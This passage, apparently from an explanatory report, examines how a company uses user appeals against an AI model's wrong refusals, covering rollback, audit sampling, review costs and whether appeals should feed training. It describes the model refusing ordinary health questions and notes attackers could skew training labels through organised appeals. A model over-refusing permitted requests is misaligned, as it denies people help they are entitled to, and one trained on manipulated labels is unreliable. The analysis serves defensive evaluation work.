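Before the release, the company should write down which results would make it withdraw the update, and keep the old version ready. Going back to an old classifier is fairly simple, but withdrawing a model is harder because users also lose unrelated improvements. Neither step can undo harmful answers that people already have. After a withdrawal, the company should recheck the labels that caused the problem, or the next version may learn the same behaviour.

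### Who appeals next

Each release changes which users appeal. Suppose the update cuts wrong refusals from 8,000 to 3,000 a month. Users hear that appeals work, and the share of wrong refusals that lead to a confirmed appeal rises from 1.7% to 5%. Confirmed appeals then rise from 135 to 150 a month, even though wrong refusals have fallen by more than half.

Once the system answers ordinary health questions, a larger share of the remaining appeals will be about borderline requests. Reviewers will probably disagree more often, so the company may need more reviews for each label. The company should therefore keep auditing refusals and answers every month, with the same sampling method and standard of judgment, even if the number of appeals falls.

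### Should appeals enter training at all?

A stricter policy would use appeals only to decide what to audit, not as training examples. The invented month gives some support for this, because the 135 confirmed appeals mostly concern one subject and represent only 1.7% of the estimated mistakes. People who wanted to win their appeals also chose the wording. An attacker has less influence over a random audit. To supply 1% of the sampled refusals, they would have to cause about 1% of all refusals, or 1,000 in this example.

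Appeals also become less useful as a check once the company trains on them. Agarwal and colleagues value appeals partly because the decision to contest a refusal doesn't depend on the company's own measurements. A model trained on this month's appeals may do well on similar ones next month without improving on anything else.

The main argument against the stricter policy is that it requires many more reviews. Having two reviewers check each of 1,000 random refusals takes 2,000 reviews to find 80 mistakes, or 25 per mistake. The company has to review the appeals anyway to settle the remedies, so confirming the 150 merits overturns takes only 150 more reviews and gives 135 labels. Appeals can also reveal rare mistakes. If a classifier wrongly blocks 50 questions about one medical device, a random audit of 1,000 refusals has only a 39% chance of including any of them.

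Under the stricter policy, an appeal about the device could still prompt the company to review all 50 refusals. The 50 would include the appealed refusal, and it would be odd to exclude it while training on the other 49. In either case, a reviewer decides the label. It matters more whether the number of appeals determines how much the model trains on a subject.

For cybersecurity and dangerous biology, the stricter policy is probably worth the extra effort, because a few bad labels could do serious harm. The company can use an appeal to find a problem, then have reviewers select or write a balanced set of requests that the model should answer and requests that it should refuse. For a request to write a rude limerick, training directly on confirmed appeals, with a limit on their influence, takes little effort and carries little risk. Even under the stricter policy, an organised campaign could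 direct reviewers to its favourite subject, so the company should reserve a fixed part of each audit for refusals chosen at random.
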